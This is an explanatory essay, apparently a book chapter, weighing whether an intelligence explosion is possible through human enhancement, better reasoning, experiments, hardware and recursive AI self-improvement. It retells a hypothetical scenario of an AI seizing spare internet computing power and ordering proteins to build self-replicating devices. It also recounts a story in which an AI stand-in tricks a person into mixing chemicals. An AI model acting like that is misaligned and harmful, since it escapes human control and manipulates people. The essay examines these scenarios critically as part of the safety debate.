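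In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what selection could achieve once geneticists knew far more than they did then. Their estimates of 4.2 points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten and 18.8 for the best of a hundred match the bottom row. In a 2018 study of 1.1 million people, James Lee and colleagues produced scores that explained 7 to 10% of the variance in cognitive performance, so the present technique is much closer to the upper rows.

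Real gains are probably smaller than the table suggests. Part of a score's predictive power comes from differences between families, which don't help parents choose among their own embryos. For example, a variant that makes parents more likely to fill the house with books could be associated with their children's test scores, but all their embryos would grow up in the same house. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly of European descent. Many patients have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the highest-scoring one may not lead to a birth. If the parents then use the second best of ten, the expected gain falls from about 5 points to 3.4.

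Five points is also only an average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling slightly less than two-thirds of the time. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues tested this kind of selection on height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven families.

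Companies have begun selling IQ predictions for embryos. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 for a service that included them, and that Herasight charged up to $50,000. The geneticist Shai Carmi told the newspaper that current models explained about 5 to 10% of the differences in cognitive ability, and that choosing among ten embryos would gain about three or four IQ points. Companies can check their predictions on adult siblings, but children born to customers who signed up in 2025 would still be babies in 2026, too young to show whether selection had raised their adult IQ.

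Shulman and Bostrom also considered *iterated embryo selection*, in which a laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. They put the upper limit of the gain at 65 IQ points for five rounds and 130 for ten. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but the work in humans is much less advanced. In 2025 Nuria Marti Gutierrez, Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues made egg cells from human skin cells. Only about 9% of those they fertilized developed into early embryos, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the technique worked, a genetic score that is only roughly right would become less reliable with every round, because selection would produce combinations of genes that nobody has studied.

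### Mice that learned faster

Breeding cleverer people is slow to test, but researchers have altered the brains of mice and then given altered and ordinary mice the same training. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps strengthen connections between neurons. Young animals normally have more NR2B than adults.

The researchers let altered and ordinary mice explore two objects for five minutes, and later replaced one object with a new one. A mouse that remembers the old object spends more time on the new one. After an hour, both groups remembered. After one day and after three days, the altered mice remembered much better, but the difference was gone within a week. The altered mice also learned to find a hidden platform in a pool sooner, although the ordinary mice caught up with practice. When a tone that had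 signaled an electric shock became harmless, the altered mice stopped fearing it sooner, so they had not simply become more fearful.

In 2013, Xiaoning Han, Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported transplanting human glial progenitor cells into the brains of newborn mice. These cells produce glia, which support neurons and influence how they communicate. Many grew into large human astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, which passed on chemical signals about three times as fast as the mouse cells. As adults, the mice learned to fear a tone more quickly and made fewer errors in a maze. *New Scientist* later reported that they froze about four times as long as ordinary mice when they heard the tone. Mice that received glial cells from other mice did not improve, so the operation itself can't explain the result.

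In both experiments, the altered mice started with no more knowledge of the objects, the maze or the tone than unaltered mice, but they learned more from the same training or remembered it longer. This is some of the most direct biological evidence for the same-data reading.

The gains were narrow, though. Ordinary mice can also learn these tasks, so the results show better sample efficiency but not an ability to solve new kinds of problems. Gains on one task also may not generalize to others. In 2014 Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues gave mice the human version of *Foxp2*, a gene that affects speech in people. The mice learned faster when a task let them move from remembering a place to following a habit, but not when it tested either kind of learning separately. Alterations can also have harmful side effects. The mice with extra NR2B were more sensitive to lasting pain, which may be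 one reason NR2B levels evolved to fall in adulthood.

### Editing many genes

Embryo selection can only use variants that the parents already have. Editing could in principle add any variant, and could change hundreds at once. In 2023, GeneSmith and kman proposed on LessWrong to do this in adults by sending gene-editing molecules to cells throughout the brain. Adults would keep their education, so if this worked, it would be a case of the trained-mind reading.

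The gene edits doctors have demonstrated are much more modest. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease that regulators first approved in 2023, edits one site in blood cells outside the body. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an edit designed for his particular mutation, which had stopped his liver from clearing ammonia. Both treatments correct the effects of a serious mutation rather than raise a healthy person's ability. The brain is also harder to reach than blood or the liver.

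Intelligence also has no single mutation to correct. Suppose an editor changes 100 variants, and each change adds 0.2 IQ points if the variant affects intelligence. If all 100 do, the gain is 20 points. But genome studies usually identify a stretch of DNA, and the variant they flag is often only near the one that affects intelligence. If only 40 of the 100 edits change the right variant, the gain is 8 points. Every edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere.

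Some variants probably affect intelligence by changing how the brain develops before birth, so editing them in an adult may do nothing. Editing an embryo avoids this problem but has other risks. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro, Dieter Egli and colleagues tried to repair a mutation that causes blindness in human embryos and found that cutting the DNA often made cells lose part or all of the chromosome. Scientists have edited many sites at once in pigs, but nobody has shown that editing many variants raises intelligence in any animal.

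### Electrodes in the brain

Brain–computer interfaces have progressed much further, mostly in restoring lost abilities. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man could write 90 characters a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting, while electrodes recorded his brain activity and software turned it into text. In 2023 the same group enabled a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that another participant's system decoded 97.5% of words correctly.

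These are remarkable results for people who can't otherwise communicate, but ordinary conversation is faster, at about 160 words a minute. The interface gives the participant a new way to express thoughts, but there's no reason to expect it to improve the thoughts themselves.

Memory experiments are closer to raising ability. In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues reported stimulating the brains of 25 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, while they memorized lists of words. Software monitored their brain activity and triggered stimulation only when it predicted that they would forget a word. This raised the chance of recalling a word by about 15%. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have been restoring impaired memory. It is unknown whether it would help a healthy person remember more than usual.

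People often argue for brain implants on the grounds that a direct connection to a computer would let us take in information much faster. Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the slow part is making sense of them. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister made a similar point in 2024, when they estimated that people think and act at only about ten bits a second, whether typing, playing a video game or memorizing cards. If they are right, someone who received a textbook instantly through an implant would still need time to read it. A future implant might do some of the thinking itself, but then most of the improvement would come from the computer, which could work just as well outside the body.

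### Copying an educated brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running it on a computer, which wouldn't require improving the brain. An emulation of a physicist would start with her education, because the scan would record the connections that store what she had learned. An emulation of a newborn's brain would still have to go through a childhood to learn. Speeding up the physicist's emulation would have the same benefits and delays as speeding up any other trained mind.

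A copy of a scanned brain keeps what the original learned only if the scan captures what learning changed, which may include the wiring, the strength of each connection and the chemistry inside the cells. Biologists published an almost complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. Worms of the same strain have largely the same wiring, so a wiring diagram would reveal little about what one worm had learned.

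Brain scanning has improved a great deal. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and help to start feeding. In the same year, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres would take up nearly two million petabytes. Storage may become cheap enough for that, but nobody has yet shown that an emulation of any animal retains what the original had learned.

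### Two decades of upbringing

A change made before birth also takes decades to contribute to research, because the child has to grow up first. If parents choose an embryo in 2026, their child will finish school in about 2045 and could begin independent research around 2055. The child might learn faster and finish a few years early, but even very gifted children need time to mature physically and to learn what other people already know.

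Good's loop would be slow if each generation of researchers had to choose and raise the next. At 25 years a round, four rounds would take a century. Iterated embryo selection could fit several genetic generations into a few years of laboratory work, but the resulting children would still take as long to grow up. An educated person also can't be copied the way a trained network can, so each child must be taught from the beginning, even an identical twin of an exceptional physicist.

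Tools and treatments for adults would avoid most of this delay. An adult who gets a better computer may need weeks or months to learn to use it well, but keeps thirty years of education. Adult gene editing and memory implants could work on a similar timetable if they ever raised a healthy person's ability, which neither has yet done.

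## Whether a better mind could answer questions by thought alone

A physicist with thirty years of education still can't know the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A physicist with a faster or better-designed brain might guess the result correctly more often, or notice that an older experiment had already answered the question. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on this kind of insight, because they involve a machine taking only days to solve problems that have defeated people for decades.

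### Two kinds of oracle

In computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can work out in principle, an *oracle* is a black box that correctly answers any question of a certain type in a single step. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939. He had already shown that no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. He then imagined a machine that could consult an oracle about such questions. He did not explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it could not be a machine.

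Mathematicians use oracles to compare problems. If an oracle for one problem would let you solve another, then the second is in that sense no harder than the first. Mathematicians don't have to explain where an oracle's answers come from, because nobody is proposing to build one.

An *oracle AI* is an AI that people might build and confine to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in 2012 as a safety measure. It would be an ordinary program that might give a wrong answer, take a long time, or reply that it needs more data.

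Critics complain that some forecasters treat a more intelligent machine as what Turing called an oracle, though the critics don't put it in his terms. They say these forecasters name a hard problem, such as curing cancer, and have the machine return the answer, without explaining what evidence it used or who collected it.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls this mistake "thinkism." He attacked it in a 2008 post of that name on his blog, The Technium. He quoted a scenario in which a machine takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later, it solves the protein folding problem, which is to work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later, a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more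 advanced ones.

Kelly wrote that anyone who believes a better mind could answer questions by thought alone has confused intelligence with work. No mind could find out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to do the missing experiments, and many take months or years because cellular processes take time. A simulated cell can run faster, but someone has to test the simulation against a real one. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, but not immediately.

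The scenario includes laboratories and a courier, so it doesn't rely on thought alone. But it leaves out the failed attempts that protein design usually involves. Every protein has the right shape and fits the others on the first attempt.

One step in the scenario, predicting the shapes of proteins, has proved more realistic than it sounded. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. But it had trained on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. The data for a much better predictor already existed, and until AlphaFold 2 nobody had found a good enough way to learn from it.

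Kelly also claimed that physicists a thousand times as clever would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That goes a little too far, because in 1964 several physicists worked out on paper that the particle we now call the Higgs boson might exist. But their theory didn't predict its mass, and rival theories didn't include the particle. Nobody could be sure it was real until 2012, when researchers found it with a collider 27 kilometres around.

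*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into how much a mind can conclude from the data it has and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On what a mind can conclude, it argues that people have often had everything they needed for a discovery and not made it. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew in one until 1783. (Even the Montgolfier brothers, who built that balloon, didn't rely on thought alone. They sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel first.)

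Another of its examples is a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits of information. A mind may need very little new data once it knows what to look for. But the participants had already seen pictures of Napoleon, and someone who had never heard of him couldn't have named him from even the sharpest portrait.

*Think Twice* suggests that a machine could run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, or choose more useful experiments to begin with. One robotic system of the time already ran 1,536 chemical tests in a single batch. *Think Twice* concedes that physical tests would still have to confirm any simulation, so it doesn't answer Kelly completely. But it weakens his case, because a better mind might need fewer experiments than people do for the same research.

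### What ten tosses can show

A coin makes the objection precise. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that the coin lands heads 50% of the time or that it lands heads 60% of the time, and that both seem equally likely at first. You toss it ten times and get seven heads. That result is more likely with the 60% coin, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{7} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{3} \approx 1.83$$

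The odds began even, so they are now 1.83 to 1, and the probability that you have the 60% coin is 1.83 ÷ 2.83, or about 65%.

Anyone with a calculator can work out this answer, and a more powerful computer couldn't improve on it without more tosses. If ninety more tosses bring the total to 70 heads out of 100, the odds rise to about 430 to 1 and the probability to 99.8%.

This assumes that somebody has listed every possibility. Suppose you had also considered a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and thought all three equally likely at the start. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the 70% coin would have a probability of about 90%, and the 60% coin only about 10%. The same tosses now lead to a different answer because someone thought of a better hypothesis. A better mind can't improve on the right answer to a well-posed question, but it may notice that a possibility was missing from the list.

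A better mind may also look for other evidence. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had a machine that tossed a coin so regularly that it always landed the same way up. A coin toss is ordinary mechanics, so anyone who could measure the speed and spin precisely enough could predict the result much more than 60% of the time, but those measurements would be new data.

### Benthall's four factors

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used this kind of reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. He treated intelligence largely as skill at prediction, and prediction as Bayesian updating, the calculation in the coin example. On this view, a system could improve its predictions in four ways, and he asked how much it could achieve through each by modifying itself.

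| Factor | How a system might improve it | Limit, according to Benthall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Calculate the update more exactly | A perfect update |
| Speed | Find a faster way to calculate it | The hardware it runs on |
| Prior | Start with better expectations | The true prior, which it can't reach by its own efforts |
| Data | Collect more informative observations | None |

A system can change its own code to gain accuracy and speed, but only up to a limit. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior, because a prior is by definition whatever it believed before it had evidence. It can always use better data, but has to get them from the world. Benthall concluded that a system trying to predict better would mostly need faster hardware and better data, and that both depend on its surroundings. He thought an explosion driven by self-modification alone very unlikely, and suggested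 that people worry instead about who controls and stores data. (He also has an equation for how intelligence might grow, but this argument doesn't depend on it.)

The limits are real, but we can know that a limit exists and still know little about how far we are from it. In the coin example, a pocket calculator reaches perfect accuracy, but in most real problems nothing comes close. Three hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10<sup>90</sup> ways, far more than the 10<sup>73</sup> atoms in Ashby's estimate for the visible universe, so no computer could check every combination. Practical systems use approximations, and a better approximation might help a great deal. Large gains in speed are possible too. Better algorithms alone made Kurzweil's planning problem about 43,000 times as fast to solve.

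The prior is less fixed than it appears in Benthall's table. A machine can't improve its own prior without evidence, but it can build a successor that starts with everything it has learned. In his model, the machine has every hypothesis in mind from the start. Scientists don't, and some of their greatest advances came from thinking of a new hypothesis, like the third coin.

Experiments in training language models repeatedly on the same text suggest that ordinary methods leave much of the data unused. Benthall's argument therefore gives good reason to think that self-modification can't go on forever without new hardware or data, but hardly any reason to think it would stop soon.

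In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly asked what evidence we have that humans are not the limit of intelligence. This is hard to answer for intelligence in general but easy for particular skills. AlphaGo Zero showed within days that the best human Go players had been well short of the limit, and AlphaFold showed the same for predicting protein structures.

### An apple and a blade of grass

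Several years before Benthall made the argument from limits, Yudkowsky addressed it in "That Alien Message", a short story he published in 2008. He wrote that when people hear that something has a bound, they assume the bound is modest, but the power output of a supernova has a bound too.

In the story, the people of an unusually intelligent Earth see stars begin to brighten and dim, one change per second. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture of another universe. They study it for ten years before a second picture arrives, and by then they have narrowed the explanations to two main theories. The second picture fits only one of them, and physicists then propose equations, still incomplete, for how things move in that universe. The senders think extremely slowly and aren't very clever. Yudkowsky meant the people of Earth to stand for an AI, and the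 senders for us.

He concluded that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available to him. He also claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple, and might guess it from one frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

A single yes-or-no observation can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities. With a million equally likely hypotheses, a perfect reasoner could therefore find the right one in about 20 well-chosen observations. A reasoner that eliminated a quarter each time would need about 48, and one that eliminated only 1% would need about 1,375. Nobody has measured how efficiently human scientists use observations, but if they resemble the last of these, a better mind could learn as much as they do from about a seventieth of the data.

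An observation can eliminate hypotheses only if it bears on the question. A computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that a video of falling apples hardly bears on gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that a gentle breeze pushes them with several billion times the force. In the video they fall side by side, not towards each other, and a viewer who doesn't know about the Earth would take this as evidence against Newton's theory. Many simpler explanations would fit, such as the camera being in an accelerating spaceship. Detecting the attraction between ordinary objects takes a deliberate experiment. When Henry Cavendish measured it in the 1790s, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

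titotal also played a trick on the reader. The essay shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites the reader to think about how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures came from computer graphics programs that contained no theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky could answer that he said only that general relativity would be under consideration. The spaceship example supports this reply, because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the thought that someone in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. A very good mind might well start from a falling apple and arrive at Einstein's equations, but it would also arrive at many others. To choose among them, it would need observations like those that persuaded physicists, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

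The events of the story fit this better than its moral does. When the third picture arrives, people have to make major changes to a theory that the cleverest physicists alive had worked on for years. Later, to build something in the other universe, they read its inhabitants' physics papers and trick one inhabitant into mixing chemicals from several laboratories.

### Fewer experiments, better chosen

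A better mind may waste fewer experiments even if it still needs them. Suppose exactly one of a thousand blood samples contains a virus, and a test takes a week but can detect the virus in a mixture of many samples.

| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test the samples one at a time | Up to 999 | Up to 19 years |
| Mix half of them, test, and repeat with the half that has the virus | 10 | 10 weeks |
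| Test ten carefully chosen mixtures at once | 10 | 1 week |

The last method is to number the samples in binary, using ten digits. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second contains every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives the number of the infected sample.

*Think Twice* guessed that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, and in this example it would. But nobody can guarantee finding the sample in fewer than ten tests, since nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases, and even the most intelligent experimenter would need at least a week to get the answer. The example is also unusually favorable to a clever experimenter, because researchers who want to know why cells age don't have a list of a thousand explanations,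 one of which must be right.

### Questions that need no experiment

Mathematicians can settle a question without observing anything, because a theorem follows from axioms and definitions that people have already written down. Mathematics is therefore where a better mind could come closest to being an oracle, but it couldn't become one even there, because Turing's result means that no program can settle every mathematical question.

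On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, many of them claimed solutions to open problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat claims about a single agent as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

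Many of the proofs are unverified too. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported that OpenAI withdrew the three for errors. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) added that others had needed corrections because mistakes invalidated their conclusions. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expected errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version.

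If he is right, anyone who could think hard enough about what mathematicians already knew could have found a lot of new mathematics. Kelly's objection has little force in mathematics. But the model had presumably learned from a great deal of human work in the field, it spent hours of computation on a typical result, and by OpenAI's account it failed to solve thousands of the problems.

Checking the answers also takes work. Lean verifies only the statement someone has written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of the model's best-known proof, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version didn't match the proof in the accompanying paper, although Hansen thought the Lean version probably did solve the problem. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved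 one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether solutions of the equations can break down. A proof can settle that because people wrote the equations, but finding out how real water behaves in the conditions where the equations fail requires observing water.

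### Questions for the laboratory

Some questions about nature are already partly answered in papers that nobody has read together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no laboratory, read in some medical papers that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and in others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers, often have unusually viscous blood. He found no paper that connected the two findings, and suggested fish oil as a treatment. He had reached a good hypothesis by thought alone, but finding out whether fish oil worked required a clinical trial. A small trial later reported a benefit for some patients.

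Machines can now propose hypotheses much faster than people can. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In 2025 they described giving the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on language models, before they had published their answer. Two days later it had produced five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched theirs. But the researchers knew it was right only because they had already done the experiments, and their earlier papers contained some of the clues. The system would have saved them years of working out which idea to test, but they would still have had to test it.

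In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs robotic laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had found a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost was about 40% lower than with the best earlier recipe.

GPT-5 was trained on far more biochemistry than any person could read, and it still needed tens of thousands of tests to improve one recipe. This looks much more like Kelly's picture of research than like an oracle. To judge how well the model chose mixtures, we would need to compare it with another method given the same robots and the same number of mixtures.

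### Where prediction runs out

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even someone with the right theory soon loses track of what will happen. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast remains useful for

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{largest tolerable error}}{\text{error at the start}}\right) \text{ days}$$

If *d* is two days and a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Instruments ten times as precise would add less than a week, and instruments a thousand times as precise would only double the range. Weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow so fast that no instruments could extend detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks.

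The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that such limits on prediction also limit how intelligent anything can be, because decisions depend on predictions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that the limits exist but argues that there is no reason to think people are close to them. It cites a tournament in which members of the public forecast world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. In the first year, the best forecasters had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others, on a scale where someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They had no secret information and were rarely experts on the question, but they worked harder at it, and some of their advantage probably came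 from looking up more facts.

Weather forecasting had room for improvement too. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of past weather, was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of their measures. GraphCast improved forecasts by learning more from old observations, but it did not make next month's weather predictable.

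Limits on prediction also matter less for someone who can keep reacting. Ashby's thermostat holds the water at the right temperature without forecasting who will turn on a tap, and a pilot can land an aircraft without predicting the gusts over the next hour. A machine with fast, accurate instruments might control many things it couldn't predict, but it would have to keep observing them.

### Amodei's list

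Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists most of these limits. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects AI to transform science, so he has no obvious motive to play down its potential. He asked what would hold back a large population of AI systems more capable than Nobel prizewinners. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argued that extra intelligence achieves little when something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

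He named five possible limits. Processes in the outside world take time, so an experiment may have to wait for cells to grow or machinery to move. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic or otherwise too complex to predict much further ahead. People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Physical laws set some absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

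Amodei thought that most of these limits would loosen with time. Intelligent systems could design faster experiments, replace animal tests with tests on cells in a dish, or help build a better collider. He guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

Faster thinking alone could not fulfil Amodei's forecast unless biologists now spend at least nine-tenths of their time thinking rather than waiting for results. This seems very unlikely, because biology depends on growing cells, breeding mice and following patients for years. The forecast therefore depends on AI systems finding quicker experiments, or ways to manage with far fewer.

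## What an intelligence explosion would need from hardware and design

An intelligence explosion would only require a machine that is good at building a successor even better than itself at building successors. The machine would not have to be able to answer every question by thought alone. Whether better hardware and design could keep this process going depends on how much each round improves this ability and how long each round takes.

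### The premises

In Chalmers's version of Good's argument, people build human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any person, and that AI starts the progression to superintelligence. The step past human level relies on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve. Machine learning is probably an extendible method, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Having children is not, because parents have no reliable way to make each generation more intelligent than the last.

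Reaching superintelligence by having machines design better machines depends on the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent machine is at least proportionately better at designing machines. The thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 rounds from human level are enough (1.1<sup>49</sup> ≈ 107), even if progress then stops.

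The thesis also doesn't specify how long a round takes. Chalmers expects the rounds to be quick because the machines would run on much faster hardware than our brains. In his argument, though, the gain in each round has to come from better design, broadly defined to include better ways of learning.

Chalmers lists several ways the argument could fail. Intelligence might have a limit not far above the human level, or each gain might be smaller than the last. Machines might keep getting better at programming without improving at anything else people care about. People might also decide not to build them, and he thinks a lack of will is the most likely obstacle.

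David Chalmers worries less that intelligence will hit a ceiling than that each round of improvement will bring smaller gains. His answer to this worry is that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and that Turing's machines probably couldn't design anything. Thorstad seems right that the example can't support a rule about dozens of future rounds of improvement.

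Chalmers also replies, more modestly, that even if intelligence soon stopped growing, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. It would not be one in his sense, but people living through it might struggle to tell the difference.

### Chiang's missing knobs

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubted that anyone knows how to make even one round of self-improvement work. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, he complained that believers in an intelligence explosion write as if minds had hidden "intelligence knobs" that a clever enough engineer could find and turn. He didn't think we had many good candidates for such knobs.

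Chiang's example of a program that can improve itself is an optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into a form that runs faster. If it translates itself, it runs faster too. But translating itself again doesn't make it any faster, because the faster compiler makes the same improvements as before.

Developers can enlarge a machine learning network, train it on more data, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and each of these has improved results over a wide range. Unlike a better compiler, a better learning algorithm changes what the trained network can do as well as how fast it runs. But an enlarged network has to be trained before it is useful. Of these three methods, only extra computation at run time works on a system that has finished learning.

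Chiang thought that recursive self-improvement happens to civilizations. In a passage from his essay quoted by the Choe Lab (2021), a brain research group, he points out that simple tools make it possible to create complex ones. Tools for thinking, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, help people invent more powerful tools without becoming more intelligent than their ancestors.

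Chollet had earlier made an argument similar to Chiang's, and much the same reply works against both. Good's loop doesn't need one machine to improve itself in isolation. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work. A company could run thousands of copies of a trained system, and the copies could share tools as people do, without each spending twenty years growing up. The improvement would still happen in a society, as Chiang says, but the society could consist largely of machines. His objection is stronger where the loop also needs mines, power stations and chip factories, because those can't be copied as a program can.

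### When ideas become harder to find

Thorstad allows, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that growth would then stay fast for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. He argues that ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, just as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch, and that machines would face the same difficulty. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the research effort behind them rose about eighteenfold.

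But if AI does the research, the number of researchers also grows. An improvement that makes AI twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Thorstad's own figure for chips is fairly encouraging. If performance doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years. Effort grew eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of performance. Forethought gives a similar estimate for hardware. Its estimate for software is much lower, at 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, though the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6.

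Suppose each doubling of effort leads to *r* doublings of efficiency. The effort needed for the next doubling then rises by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, while the supply of AI researchers rises by a factor of 2. If the researchers can divide up the work perfectly, the next doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long as the one before.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
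|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |
| 5 | 0.57 times as long |

At Forethought's central estimate for software, progress would slowly accelerate. At the low end of its range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and the explosion would soon end. Thorstad is therefore right that ideas getting harder to find could prevent an explosion, but the evidence doesn't show that this would happen.

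He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much power runs through them. Forethought accepts that there are limits, but estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with roughly the present technology and about a millionfold before reaching a basic limit on energy efficiency.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

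In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the balance between effort and difficulty into an equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Faster hardware can raise optimization power by letting AI designers do more work in a day, and a promising new architecture might lower recalcitrance for a while.

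Bostrom supposed that a constant amount of human effort would double a system's intelligence every 18 months. Each doubling adds more than the last, so recalcitrance must be falling as intelligence rises. If *I* is intelligence, recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. He then let the system join in the design work. His results follow if *I* starts at 1 and the system's effort, which is equal to *I*, is at first the same as the human effort:

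$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,(1 + I)\,I, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{18} \text{ per month}$$

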